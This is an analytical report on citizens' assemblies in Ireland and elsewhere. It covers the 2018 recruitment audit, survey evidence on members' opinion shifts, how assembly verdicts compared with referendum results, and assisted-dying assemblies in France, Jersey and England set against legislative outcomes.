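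### The recruitment audit of 2018

The secretariat found a cruder fault after the weekend of 13–14 January 2018, when the Assembly discussed how the state should run referendums. A random check on recruitment revealed a problem with seven of the 13 members who had just joined. One recruiter had signed up all seven by telephone over Christmas, after asking friends and family for suggestions, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*. Newstalk, an Irish radio station, reported that the recruitment company had suspended the recruiter.

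RED C then audited its work for the Assembly since 2016 and called the case isolated. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* reports that three other recruiters had found the six remaining replacements properly, and that the organizers had agreed to pay recruiters more for this late and difficult search. The seven left the Assembly, and Laffoy ruled that four of the weekend's votes were too close to stand without them, including two that had passed with 51 and 52 percent.

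The seven people attended only that one weekend, so they had no part in the abortion votes nine months earlier. The public has to rely largely on RED C's audit of itself to judge how the members who did vote on abortion were recruited. As a safeguard against this fault, the script for RED C's follow-up calls in 2016 included a question about whether a friend or relative had recommended the person, but the secretariat, not RED C, caught the problem in 2018.

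When the news broke three months before the referendum, the Pro Life Campaign, which opposed repeal, asked for an investigation of everything that had happened at the Assembly. Save the 8th, another campaign against repeal, called the Assembly an "unrepresentative sham", as the British anti-abortion group SPUC reported in *"Unrepresentative sham" of a Citizen's Assembly throws abortion referendum into dispute*. Save the 8th's better arguments had little to do with the seven recruits. It pointed out that even a perfect random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of around ten points, which is correct but cannot account for a gap of 25 points. It also pointed out that the organizers had rejected the company's advice to pay members. That decision bears directly on self-selection, which would have skewed the membership even if every recruiter had followed the rules.

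### Gains at weekends and losses between them

Members answered two surveys each weekend, so the results show when opinion moved. The table gives the average answer to the general question, where 5 means strong agreement that the constitution should change, and the share of members who rejected the current position on abortion.

| Weekend | General question, Saturday | General question, Sunday | Strongly reject abortion position, Saturday (%) | Strongly reject, Sunday (%) | All who reject it, Saturday (%) | All who reject it, Sunday (%) |
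|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 | 3.86 | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2 | 3.68 | 3.87 | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 38 | 51 | 62 | 74 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 4.20 | 48 | 56 | 84 | 79 |
| 5 | 4.01 | 4.05 | 52 | 62 | 77 | 86 |

Support for changing the constitution rose during every weekend and slipped in three of the four gaps between them. The share of members who strongly rejected the abortion clause followed the same pattern, rising 8 to 13 points during weekends and falling 3 or 4 points in between. But the total share who rejected the clause jumped by ten points in the month before the fourth weekend, then fell during that weekend, when members listened to the recordings of six women and heard from the 17 campaigning groups.

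The gains within weekends are real changes of mind, at least in the third weekend. All 89 members present answered on Saturday and four fewer answered on Sunday, yet nine more people strongly rejected the clause. The losses between weekends are harder to interpret because the group changed. In each of the three gaps where support for constitutional change slipped, more people answered on the next Saturday than on the Sunday before, so some of them had missed the last meeting or had only just joined. Support rose in the remaining gap, which had no newcomers. The share strongly rejecting the abortion clause fell before the fifth weekend only because more people answered. The total rose from 84 to 91, while the number strongly rejecting the clause stayed at 47. Only the first slip on the general question is clearly too big to be explained this way, since the number who strongly agreed fell from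 24 to 15 although seven more people answered.

If some of the weekend effect did wear off at home, members may have found a speaker convincing on Sunday but less so four to seven weeks later, or the other people in the room may have influenced them.

The last weekend is the best evidence that the group influenced its members' views, because they heard no new witnesses. They spent it voting, after Laffoy had gone over the legal advice again. On Saturday morning, ten members still agreed that the constitutional position on abortion should remain as it was. Later that day, 12 members voted to keep the clause in full and 79 voted against. On Sunday, when everyone knew the result, only five members agreed with the current position. Nearly all of the final nine-point rise in support for change happened that weekend, though some opponents may simply have accepted that they had lost, and others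 may not have filled in the form.

### Same-sex marriage at the Convention

The same team surveyed the Convention on Saturday and Sunday mornings, and this time they could ask about the topic itself from the start. *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) reports how many members changed sides on seven topics. Between 57 and 75 percent of members responded to the surveys, a much lower rate than at the later Assembly. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and group sizes in the article.

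| Topic | Opposed change on Saturday | Moved to favour it | Favoured change on Saturday | Moved to oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 11 | 7 | 40 | 2 |
| Women in the home | 4 | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| Women in politics | 5 | 2 | 49 | 1 |
| Emigrants' votes | 9 | 3 | 36 | 2 |
| Blasphemy | 9 | 1 | 34 | 4 |
| Voting age | 24 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Electoral system | 11 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| All seven | 73 | 22 | 261 | 16 |

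Across all the Convention's topics, 30 percent of the initial opponents of a change had come to favour it by Sunday, while 6 percent of its initial supporters had moved the other way. The percentages differ so much mainly because supporters initially outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. The numbers of people who switched were closer, with 22 moving towards change and 16 away from it. Careless or wavering answers would produce the same effect without any persuasion.

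Same-sex marriage stands out because seven of the 11 initial opponents (64 percent) changed sides. Those seven make up almost a third of all the conversions in the table. All 11 were randomly selected citizens, because the six politicians who answered were already in favour. Two supporters moved the other way, and support among the 51 people who answered both surveys rose from 78 to 88 percent. That is a substantial shift in one weekend, but only nine people changed sides. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about 18 percent of the time.

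The survey shows that most respondents who supported same-sex marriage after the weekend had already supported it beforehand, which the ballot could not show. Of the 45 who favoured it on Sunday, 38 had favoured it on Saturday, before any witness spoke. Jim Sheehan's careful evidence on children may have reassured some of them, but the survey could not measure this because a reassured supporter would give the same answer as before.

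The respondents were also not quite typical of the Convention's members. The ballot had 79 votes for same-sex marriage and 19 against. If those figures are numbers of members, and if people voted as they answered, only six of the 19 opponents appear in the matched surveys, and the other 13 skipped at least one form. Nobody knows whether those 13 had been opposed all along or changed their minds over the weekend, so the true balance of changes could be less favourable than seven to two.

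### What only a comparison group could settle

The Assembly's abortion weekends ran from November 2016 to April 2017, during a national debate on abortion. Members spent weeks at home between meetings, reading the news and talking to their families. If undecided people across the country were also making up their minds, part of the shift would have happened without any Assembly. A single national poll in the middle of the period cannot show whether public opinion was changing.

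The Assembly's substitutes would have made a good comparison group. RED C recruited 99 of them alongside the 99 members in the autumn of 2016, at the same doors and with closely matching quotas. The substitutes had also agreed to give up their weekends, so self-selection should have affected both groups in much the same way. If the researchers had sent the same questionnaire in November and April to the substitutes who stayed at home, they could have separated the effect of the Assembly from the effect of the news. Surveying both groups in November would also have shown how liberal the recruits were before the Assembly began hearing evidence.

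Even this would not have separated the effects of the Assembly's different parts. Members heard lawyers and doctors, listened to women who had faced crisis pregnancies, argued at their tables and saw which way the majority was leaning. Farrell and colleagues say they have no data on whether undecided members became better informed or moved towards the majority view, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarisation" predicts. To separate the effects, a researcher needs an information-only group that gets the materials but does not take part in the discussions.

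A further difficulty is that members held discussions at tables of up to eight. If one persuasive member changed the minds of three neighbours, these would be counted in the statistical tests as three independent changes. Suiter, Farrell and Harris, in *The Evolution of Citizens' Attitudes towards questions of Reform*, set out to examine whether such group dynamics pulled members towards a common view. Without a correction for this influence, the p-value of 0.026 for the abortion shift is probably too small.

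The abortion question also recorded only members' conclusions. Members who came to reject the clause would have given the same answer whether they decided after the barrister's legal advice, a recording, or a lunch conversation with someone who had made up her mind.

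## Irish assembly verdicts compared with polls and referendum votes

Irish governments have put four recommendations of the Convention and the 2016–18 Assembly to the whole electorate, so anyone can compare the members' verdicts with the public's. Admirers of the Irish bodies think the comparison reflects well on them. *Five lessons from the referendum defeats* (The Irish Times, 2024) describes it as proven that assemblies accurately reflect what the wider public wants. *The Death of Conservative Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) concluded from the abortion referendum that the Assembly had been "quite representative of voters".

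### Four verdicts that reached the voters

The figures below come mostly from *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (2020) by Oran Doyle and Rachael Walsh, who teach law at Trinity College Dublin and sat on the Assembly's advisory group.

| Question | Members for change (%) | Voters for change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage (referendum in 2015) | 79 | 62 |
| Lowering the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 (2015) | 50 | 27 |
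| Changing the Eighth Amendment (2018) | 87 | 66 |
| Changing the clause on blasphemy (2018) | 61 | 65 |

Members and voters took the same side in three of the four cases. Members were 17 percentage points more favourable than voters on marriage, 21 on abortion and 23 on the president's age. These gaps all exceed the margin of error of about ten points.

Politicians may account for much of the gap on marriage. Support among the Convention's randomly selected citizens could have been as low as 70 percent, and a random sample from an electorate that was 62 percent in favour could easily reach that level. The 2016–18 Assembly had no politicians, so its larger gap needs another explanation. Its members' starting views explain part of the gap.

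The assembly and referendum results on blasphemy matched closely, but most members had preferred a different change from the one voters approved. Once the members had decided against keeping the offence as it was, 53 percent wanted to replace it with a ban on inciting religious hatred, and 38 percent wanted simply to remove it. The government offered voters simple removal, and 65 percent voted for it.

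The 2016–18 Assembly held several ballots on abortion, so the gap between its verdict and the 2018 referendum result depends on which ballot is compared. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, a post on I-CONnect, compares the 64 percent of members who would allow abortion without restriction as to reasons with the 66 percent who voted yes in the referendum, and calls this "a striking correlation". But the referendum was on whether parliament should have the power to regulate abortion, and the Assembly's ballot on that question passed with 57 percent.

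The I-CONnect comparison still has some merit, because the government had published its draft law before the campaign and voters could know that a yes vote would lead to abortion on request in early pregnancy. But voters who wanted abortion allowed only in cases such as rape also had to vote yes, so support for abortion on request was probably below 66 percent.

### What the public already thought

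On marriage, the Convention did not discover anything, because polls had already suggested a substantial majority for change.

Irish voters' views on abortion had been shifting for decades. According to Elkink and colleagues, 65 percent of voters in 1992 rejected an attempt to tighten the ban by ruling out the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion, and voters narrowly rejected another attempt in 2002. Later polls showed that opinion was still shifting while politicians avoided the subject. The telephone poll of early 2017 found a majority for repeal among people who took a side, so the Assembly's vote against the clause matched existing opinion.

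By contrast, Doyle and Walsh write that large majorities opposed abortion on request when the Assembly began, but a large majority implicitly approved it 18 months later. They think the Assembly put the idea on the political agenda and helped politicians agree on a form of amendment that could pass, although the basic push for reform came from elsewhere. Other commentators think the Assembly changed legislators' minds but not the public's. On either account, abortion on request is the best case for the claim that an assembly anticipated a change in opinion before polls showed it.

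### Recommendations that never reached the voters

The government chooses which recommendations go to a referendum, so the four in the table are not a fair sample. Doyle and Walsh counted 28 recommendations from the two bodies that would have required a constitutional amendment. Three led to amendments, on same-sex marriage, blasphemy and abortion, and voters rejected a fourth, on the president's age. By 2020 the government had turned down five of the other 24, had not responded to nine, had promised further study or a referendum on nine, and had partly carried out one through parliament's own rules.

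Doyle and Walsh explain this record by two conditions. The first is that people were already arguing about the subject and pressing for change. They name seven recommendations that met this condition, among them same-sex marriage, abortion and votes for emigrants. Three of the seven led to amendments, and none of the other 21 did. A referendum campaign uses up political capital, so a government has little reason to run one for a change that neither it nor the public has asked for.

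The other condition is that the change suited the government. Ministers disliked spending commitments and new text that judges might interpret in unexpected ways, and they preferred amendments that gave parliament more power. At the Convention, 85 percent of members wanted stronger protection for economic, social and cultural rights such as housing and health care, but the government rejected the proposal over its cost and the power it would give the courts. It also rejected citizens' initiatives, which would let the public propose laws or referendums, although 83 percent of members had supported them. The abortion amendment, by contrast, gave parliament more freedom.

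The proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates met neither condition well. The government had asked the Convention whether to shorten the president's term. Members voted against that and then, on their own initiative, recommended by 50 percent to 47 that 21-year-olds should be able to stand. The government could hold this referendum cheaply on the same day as the one on marriage, and 73 percent of voters said no. Doyle and Walsh conclude that assemblies can help a public form its will but cannot create support for a reform "out of nowhere". *Constitutional Change and Referendums in Chile and Ireland* (Paredes, Coddou Mc Manus and Suiter, 2025) reports that the marriage question also took up most of the media's attention. Most voters therefore probably heard little of the case for younger presidents.

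This selection makes assemblies seem better at predicting how people will vote than they are. If governments mostly hold referendums on changes that already have support, voters will usually agree with the assembly, whether or not its members had any special insight. Nobody knows how people would have voted on most of the other 24 proposals.

### The 2024 referendums on family and care

Article 41.2 of the Irish constitution commits the state to try to ensure that mothers need not take jobs "to the neglect of their duties in the home". In 2013, 88 percent of the Convention's members voted to change it, and 62 percent wanted the new text to cover carers outside the home as well. Five years later the government proposed simply deleting the article. A parliamentary committee delayed the plan, and parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which began work in January 2020.

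This assembly recommended replacing the article with gender-neutral language that would oblige the state to take measures to support care in the home and the wider community. A parliamentary committee endorsed the recommendation. The government instead proposed a clause that recognized care given by family members to one another and under which the state "shall strive to support" it. GCN, an Irish LGBTQ+ magazine, reported that carers and disability rights activists had grave concerns about this wording. The change fits Doyle and Walsh's account, published four years earlier, because it avoided both a firm duty to spend money and wording that courts could easily enforce.

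A separate amendment would have recognized families "founded on other durable relationships" as well as those founded on marriage. It also departed from the advice of the parliamentary committee, which had suggested a broader definition, according to JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024).

On 8 March 2024, 67.7 percent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 percent rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4 percent, according to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*. Only one of the 39 constituencies voted for the family amendment, and none voted for the care amendment. In the abortion referendum, turnout was 64 percent and Donegal was the only constituency to vote no, according to Palese's *The Irish abortion referendum* (2018).

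People who favour assemblies tend to blame the government for changing the text. According to VOA, Mary Lou McDonald, leader of Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, said the government "went on a solo run" and that there was little point in having a citizens' assembly if ministers ignored it. Her party and most of the opposition had still backed a yes vote. Others blame the campaign. CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage affected communities* notes that the government published the wording in December 2023 and left itself about six weeks to explain it. Paredes and colleagues describe the result as a clear rebuke of the government.

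The best evidence on these explanations is the *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) from Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, for which interviewers questioned 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Among those who voted against the care amendment, 25 percent complained of a lack of clarity or information, 16 percent saw no need for change and 12 percent objected to the wording. Fewer worried that the state would shed responsibility (8 percent) or mentioned the effect on carers and the people they look after (7 percent) or disability rights (5 percent).

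The Assembly's stronger text might have satisfied the last three groups, who make up 20 percent of the no voters. If all of them had switched, the yes vote would have risen from 26 to about 41 percent. If everyone who objected to the wording had switched too, it would have reached about half. The Assembly's version could therefore have won only if it had also been easier to understand, and nobody tested whether it was.

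The wording is a less convincing explanation for the family amendment's defeat. Dissatisfaction with the text was the most common reason for voting no, at 27 percent, but voters who found "durable relationships" too vague might not have liked a broader definition any better. A government can also depart from an assembly's recommendation and still win easily, as happened in the blasphemy referendum.

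The survey gives mixed evidence of a protest vote. Among people who voted against the family amendment, 66 percent thought the government had done a poor job, compared with 37 percent of those who voted for it. But only 7 percent gave distrust of the government or protest as their reason for voting no.

Pollsters did no better than the Assembly at predicting the result. A week before the vote, an Irish Times poll pointed to a yes vote on both questions, according to Democracy International, a group that campaigns for direct democracy. Even among people who had just voted, the commission's interviewers found 41 percent in favour of the family amendment, but the true figure was 32 percent. The commission ruled out sampling error and concluded that people who voted no had probably been more likely to refuse an interview.

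Earlier surveys had also overstated the yes vote. After the marriage referendum, 71 percent of people who said they had voted claimed to have voted yes, against 62 percent in the actual count, and the abortion exit poll was three points too high. Some of these people may have misremembered or misreported their vote. But if opponents of liberal reforms are less willing to spend eight minutes with an interviewer at a polling station, they are probably also less willing to spend several weekends at an assembly, which would help explain why assemblies overestimate support for change.

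### Whether an assembly changes voters' minds

An assembly could also agree with the public because it persuaded the public. Elkink and colleagues looked for signs of this in an exit poll of 3,779 voters at the 2018 abortion referendum. They asked about a third of these voters to judge three statements about the Assembly, such as that experts had been invited to inform its discussions, and counted each voter's correct answers.

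Voters who knew more about the Assembly were more likely to vote yes. Each extra correct answer about it was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a yes vote, even among people of the same age, religion, party and attitude to abortion. For someone with a two-in-three chance of voting yes, odds 40 percent higher would mean a chance of about 74 percent. The estimate falls by roughly half if skipped statements are counted as wrong answers. Trust in the Assembly made no measurable difference, although it would be expected to matter if voters were following the Assembly's lead.

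Elkink and colleagues say that the Assembly "undoubtedly" improved the information available to voters and contributed to the decisive result. Their data cannot establish this because they interviewed each voter only once, after the vote, so they do not know whether anyone learned about the Assembly before making up their mind. People who follow politics closely may also be more likely both to know about assemblies and to support reform. The researchers could not adjust for general political knowledge because they had put the questions measuring it to a different group of voters.

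One of the three statements was that only supporters of repeal were represented in the Assembly, which is false. Campaigners against repeal had attacked the Assembly as unrepresentative, so some no voters may have got this wrong because they distrusted the Assembly rather than because they knew little about it.

Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland*, found the same association in a telephone survey after the marriage referendum. People who knew more about the Convention were more likely to have voted yes, though no more likely to have voted. The researchers considered whether this simply reflected general political knowledge, and found that scores on a quiz about the referendum explained less than 1 percent of the variation in what people knew about the Convention. The quiz was an imperfect check because it covered points in dispute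 during the campaign, such as whether clergy would have to marry same-sex couples.

The 2024 survey suggests another explanation. Among people who voted for the family amendment, 57 percent knew that there had been an assembly on gender equality, compared with 41 percent of those who voted against it. General knowledge does not seem to explain the gap, because the two groups did about equally well on a question about how the constitution can be amended, with 64 and 65 percent answering correctly. People who already cared about gender equality had more reason to notice an assembly on it. Supporters of abortion reform may similarly have paid more attention to the 2016–18 Assembly, which would produce the association even if the Assembly changed nobody's vote.

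Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who sees the information. Many of them concern the Citizens' Initiative Review, which the Oregon legislature established in 2009. A randomly selected panel spends four or five days studying a proposal on the upcoming ballot, then writes a one-page statement. The state prints it in the official pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. The statement lists facts that most panellists consider accurate and important, gives arguments for and against, and usually shows how many panellists ended up on each side.

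John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch reviewed the survey experiments on American panels since 2010. *Scaling up Deliberation*, by Suiter, Muradova, Gastil and colleagues, reports that showing voters the panel's tally did not by itself predict any change in their judgements. The content of the panel's statement mattered instead. This answers part of the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that the public should not simply defer to such panels. It also means that reporting only that most assembly members approved a moral argument might persuade hardly anyone.

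Oregon's panels have mostly dealt with complicated policy, so Suiter and colleagues tried the format on a moral question in Ireland. They surveyed 776 volunteers online in the two weeks before the 2018 blasphemy referendum. A control group of 184 read only a description of the proposal. The others also read a short account of the Convention with its key findings, its arguments for and against, or both. The researchers wrote these texts from the Convention's 39-page report, and 13 of its former members confirmed that the summary was accurate.

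People who read the key findings did better than the control group on three of six factual questions. Adding the arguments for and against lowered scores on four of the six, perhaps because the opposing claims confused people. But readers who saw both the findings and the arguments felt more sympathy for people whose lives were very different from their own. Suiter and colleagues did not measure how people intended to vote, so their experiment shows that an assembly's report can inform outsiders but not that it can change how they vote.

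### Agreement and disagreement with the public

An assembly that agrees with the public, as the Convention did on marriage, looks redundant, because a poll would have given the same answer sooner and for less money. When the two disagree, comparing the votes does not show whose judgement was better. On the president's age, the members had heard the arguments and most voters had not, which counts in the members' favour, but the members were almost evenly split and a third of them were politicians. The 2024 referendums are even less useful for this comparison, because voters were not asked about what the Assembly on Gender Equality had proposed.

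The 2016–18 Assembly supported abortion on request against the polls, and the electorate later came round to it. But if Doyle and Walsh are right, the Assembly helped to bring that about by putting the idea on the agenda, so its vote was not simply a forecast. Even a perfect forecast of public opinion would not make the Assembly right about abortion. In 1983, 66.9 percent of voters put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution, and in 2018, 66.4 percent voted to replace it. An assembly that matched the public both times would have supported the amendment in 1983 and opposed it in 2018, and one of those verdicts would have been wrong unless the moral question had changed in between.

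## Records of assemblies on assisted dying and other moral questions elsewhere

A small circle of academics advised or studied most of the Irish assemblies, but assemblies on assisted dying allow a comparison with other countries and organizers. Between 2021 and 2024, mini-publics in Jersey, France and England considered nearly the same question, and in each, more than 70 percent of the members who voted supported legalization.

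Assisted dying covers assisted suicide, in which the patient takes a lethal drug, and euthanasia, in which a doctor or nurse administers it. The distinction mattered more to the members than it usually does in opinion polls.

### The French Convention on the End of Life

On 13 September 2022, France's national ethics committee published an opinion that assisted dying could be ethical, but that it would be unethical to change the law without also improving palliative care. President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day. His prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked the convention whether the existing framework for end-of-life care suited the situations people faced or needed changes, but her question did not mention assisted dying.

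The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, ran the French Convention. Recruiters called randomly generated telephone numbers, 85 percent of them mobile, and picked 184 people to reflect the population's mix of sex, age, region, type of urban area, education and occupation. As in Ireland, they did not select people by opinion, so they could not correct for supporters of assisted dying being keener to take part. Nobody dropped out of the French Convention, which kept its members much better than the Irish bodies did.

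The members met for 27 days in nine sessions between December 2022 and April 2023 and heard nearly 70 people. At the first session, speakers from Belgium and from the Swiss assisted-suicide organization Dignitas described assisted dying there. At the second, leaders of five religious communities spoke, followed by nurses, doctors, carers and palliative care staff. In January the head of the main French right-to-die association debated the head of the palliative care society, and the members also heard from philosophers and Freemasons. Fact-checkers answered questions during the sessions. Some members also visited palliative care units in their own time.

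Moral argument took up a larger share of this programme than of the Irish Assembly's programme on abortion. Members also had to work out arguments themselves. Midway through, they formed groups by opinion, ranging from those who wanted only to apply the existing law properly to those who wanted assisted dying for anyone capable of deciding, and each group wrote out its case.

The members voted on assisted dying at the sixth session, on 19 February 2023, with 75 percent in favour and 19 percent against, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. Opposition rose to 23 percent in March, and the final report gives the same figure, with 76 percent in favour. The members had heard nearly all their witnesses by February, so these votes cannot show what they thought when they arrived.

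Late shifts in opinion were small. In Ireland, most of the undecided members came to favour change. In France, the share who took neither side fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent between the votes, while support rose by one point and opposition by four (roughly seven people). The only hearing scheduled after the February vote was a round table on how doctors judge whether a patient is capable of deciding. The risk to people with impaired judgement was one of the minority's main concerns, so this session may have moved a few members, but nobody recorded members' individual reasons.

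The opponents also argued that few people knew about the 2016 Claeys-Leonetti law, which gives dying patients in unbearable pain a right to deep sedation until death, and that the state should apply it fully before going further. They feared for disabled and dependent people, and thought that legalization could destabilize a health service in which many staff were strongly reluctant to take part. The majority cited freedom of choice and the limits of sedation, and wanted to end ambiguous practices in hospitals. Much of this disagreement is about how doctors, patients and hospitals would behave under a new law. A member could share the majority's view of personal freedom and still vote no because she expected abuses.

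Unlike the Irish ballots, the French ones let members answer yes, no, abstain or "opposed to assisted dying" on the later questions about its details. Between 10 and 24 percent chose the last answer, depending on the question. The share was lowest on whether patients should be able to change their minds until the very end, which 85 percent supported for assisted suicide. Some opponents apparently preferred to vote for that safeguard.

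The members agreed much less about the form of assisted dying than about the principle. Forty percent wanted patients to choose freely between assisted suicide and euthanasia, and 28 percent wanted assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception. Another 10 percent wanted only assisted suicide and 3 percent only euthanasia. No proposal on requests from minors won a majority. The report includes all 19 models of access that the groups produced. CESE records that 92 percent of members voted to adopt the report, with 3 percent against and 5 percent abstaining. If the same people took part in both votes, at least about two-thirds of the opponents of assisted dying approved a report that recommended it, presumably because it set out their case fairly.

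Macron had promised a law in his second term, but it took more than three years. The Senate rejected the bill three times before the National Assembly passed it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld it on 14 August, and Macron signed it on 18 August. The government still had to issue decrees before the law could take effect, and 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target.

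The law covers adults with a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage whose suffering does not respond to treatment or is unbearable to them. Patients must normally take the drug themselves, and a doctor or nurse may administer it only if they are physically unable to, according to 24matins. Parliament chose the form preferred by 28 percent of the citizens' assembly's members over one preferred by 40 percent. The law also requires patients to be able to express their wishes freely, although 65 percent of the assembly's members would have allowed euthanasia for unconscious patients based on the word of a trusted person or the patient's earlier written instructions.

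### The Jersey jury

Jersey, a self-governing island of about 100,000 people near the French coast, convened a much smaller body. An online petition for assisted dying collected 1,861 signatures in 2018. The government then surveyed the public and doctors, and the health minister promised a citizens' jury, according to the Government of Jersey. The jury's 23 members met for ten sessions in the spring of 2021 to consider whether the island should permit assisted dying and, if so, under what circumstances. An independent advisory panel oversaw the process.

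The Jersey jury spent nearly 25 hours questioning experts on both sides, according to Humanists UK's *Jersey citizens’ jury pushes for legal assisted dying in final report* (2021). Humanists UK campaigns to legalize assisted dying, but its account does not conflict with the jury's own documents. Twenty-five hours is less than a third of the time the Irish Assembly gave to abortion.

The Jersey Assisted Dying Citizens' Jury voted in three steps, according to its initial report. Members voted first on whether they agreed with assisted dying in principle, then on possible conditions, and finally for or against assisted dying under the conditions the majority had chosen. A member who accepted the principle could still reject the resulting scheme. The Irish members, by contrast, had no final vote on their whole package of reasons and time limits.

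Eighteen of the 23 members (78 percent) supported assisted dying, the local station Soleil Radio reported. According to the local news site Bailiwick Express, they wanted it for residents with a terminal illness or unbearable suffering, but not for suffering caused by mental illness. They would have allowed both assisted suicide and euthanasia, with a court or specialist tribunal involved in each decision. The group was so small that three fewer votes in favor would have cut support to 65 percent.

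Jersey's ministers attached the jury's final report to the proposal they put to the island's parliament in 2021. Parliament voted in principle in 2024 to have a law drafted, and passed the law in February 2026 by 32 votes to 16. *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction* (Curphey, 2026) reports that the law received Royal Assent in July, making Jersey the first jurisdiction in the British Isles to legalise assisted dying, and that the government expects the service to open in late 2027. The law covers terminally ill people expected to live no more than six months, or 12 if they have a neurodegenerative disease (The Irish Times, *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey*, 2026). It leaves out the jury's other ground, unbearable suffering without a terminal illness.

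### The English jury

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in medicine, set up the English jury in 2024 with the public-engagement company Hopkins Van Mil. No government commissioned the jury. Thirty people took part over eight weeks from April to June, and the Council called them a representative sample of the English population.

The jury's main question was "Should the law in England be changed to permit assisted dying?" The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *England's first Citizens' Jury to explore public views on assisted dying* (2024) reports that the organizers also asked the jury to name the most important reasons for and against permitting it. This came closer to judging the arguments than the Irish ballots did, because even a firm supporter had to help decide which objections deserved to be taken seriously. The Council says in its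 briefing that the issues came from the jurors' own discussions, informed by what witnesses told them.

AOL's *Citizens' jury in England backs assisted dying for terminally ill* reports that 20 of the 28 jurors who voted wanted the law changed, seven did not and one was undecided.

One objection from opponents of assisted dying was that most of the people recruited to the jury already favoured a change in the law, as fate.scot's *Assisted dying law change backed by ‘citizens’ jury’* reports. This is a weak objection to the recruitment, because if most of the public favours a change, a representative jury has to begin with a majority in favour. But it does limit what the vote can show about the evidence, since the witnesses may have had no effect on a majority that was there from the start.

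The other complaint concerned the sponsor. Care Not Killing (2024), a group that campaigns against assisted dying, noted that the Council's director had previously run Compassion in Dying, a charity linked to the campaign for legalization, and that a leading member of the Council had chaired the charity. These links give readers reason to look closely at the choice of witnesses and the wording of the questions, though they do not show that anybody biased the programme.

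The jury had no official standing, and assisted dying remains illegal in England at the end of 2026. The House of Commons passed a bill for England and Wales by 23 votes in 2025, but opponents in the unelected House of Lords prolonged the debate until the bill ran out of time. On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas (2026), *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, Associated Press). It would have allowed assisted dying for adults with less than six months to live if two doctors and an expert panel approved. Alexandra Mullock, a professor of health law, thinks the debate is far from over (Mullock (2026), *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*).

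### Members and legislators

Legislators were less favourable than mini-public members in all three places. The table counts only people who took a side, except for Jersey, where it shows the share of all 23 members.

| Place | Mini-public's organizer | Members for (%) | Legislators for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | CESE, at the prime minister's request | 77 | 55 |
| Jersey | Government of Jersey | 78 | 67 |
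| England | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | 74 | 49 |

Self-selection could explain part of this gap, as it probably does in Ireland. Legislators also had a different task, because they had to vote on a particular text, while the French and English members were voting on whether the law should change. Opponents in the Commons focused on the text, which they called unsafe and unworkable. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, said that when he had to predict whether a patient had six months to live, he was "as often wrong as I am right". Someone who agrees with assisted dying in principle can accept that argument and vote against the bill. Jersey's jurors had settled their conditions before their final vote, so their task was the most like a legislator's, and the gap there is the smallest. But the three places differ in too many other ways for this to prove much.

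Where a law did pass, as with abortion in Ireland, it was narrower than the members wanted. Members of a mini-public do not have to win the last few votes for a bill or answer for what happens under it. This leaves them freer to follow an argument to its conclusion, but they also face fewer consequences for their mistakes.

### What the agreement could mean

Part of the close match between 71, 76 and 78 percent is luck. A random sample of 28 people can easily miss the true figure by 17 percentage points, and a sample of 23 is no more accurate. The jurors' majority for change is much less likely to be luck. If the public had been evenly divided and the jurors a random sample of it, 20 or more of 28 would have voted for change only about 2 percent of the time.

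One explanation is that the members judged well. They had time, they heard opposing speakers, and people recruited by different organizers arrived at similar answers. The French record offers some support, because opposition grew slightly during the discussion, which would be surprising if the organizers had been steering everybody towards yes. The members also attached conditions to their support and asked for better palliative care, which suggests they had not simply been talked into it.

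But a public majority for assisted dying would produce the same pattern without any deliberation. Polls in Britain and France had shown such majorities for many years before these bodies met. If members arrived with the common view and kept it after hearing both sides, the votes would have been roughly the same. Ruling this out would have required a survey of members before the first speaker and a comparison group.

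Similar witnesses are another possible cause. An assembly that wants to know how assisted dying works has to invite people from places that allow it. The French Convention heard speakers from Belgium, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Quebec and Oregon, and an Italian lawyer whose association campaigns for legalization. A country that rejected the idea has no clinics or statistics to describe, so it rarely sends a witness. The foreign speakers did not all favour the practice. Theo Boer, who spoke about the Netherlands, once served on a Dutch euthanasia review committee and now criticizes the Dutch system. Still, hearing mostly from places that allow assisted dying makes legalization look like the normal course for a country to take, and almost any organizer would make the same selection.

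The French members may also have followed official advice. Their position was close to the ethics committee's opinion, which supported a path to assisted dying together with better palliative care. Régis Aubry, a palliative care doctor and one of the opinion's two lead authors, spoke to them two weeks before the February vote. He spoke about sedation, and the members could have reached the same position without him. Still, given the resemblance, the French vote cannot count as separate confirmation of the committee's judgement.

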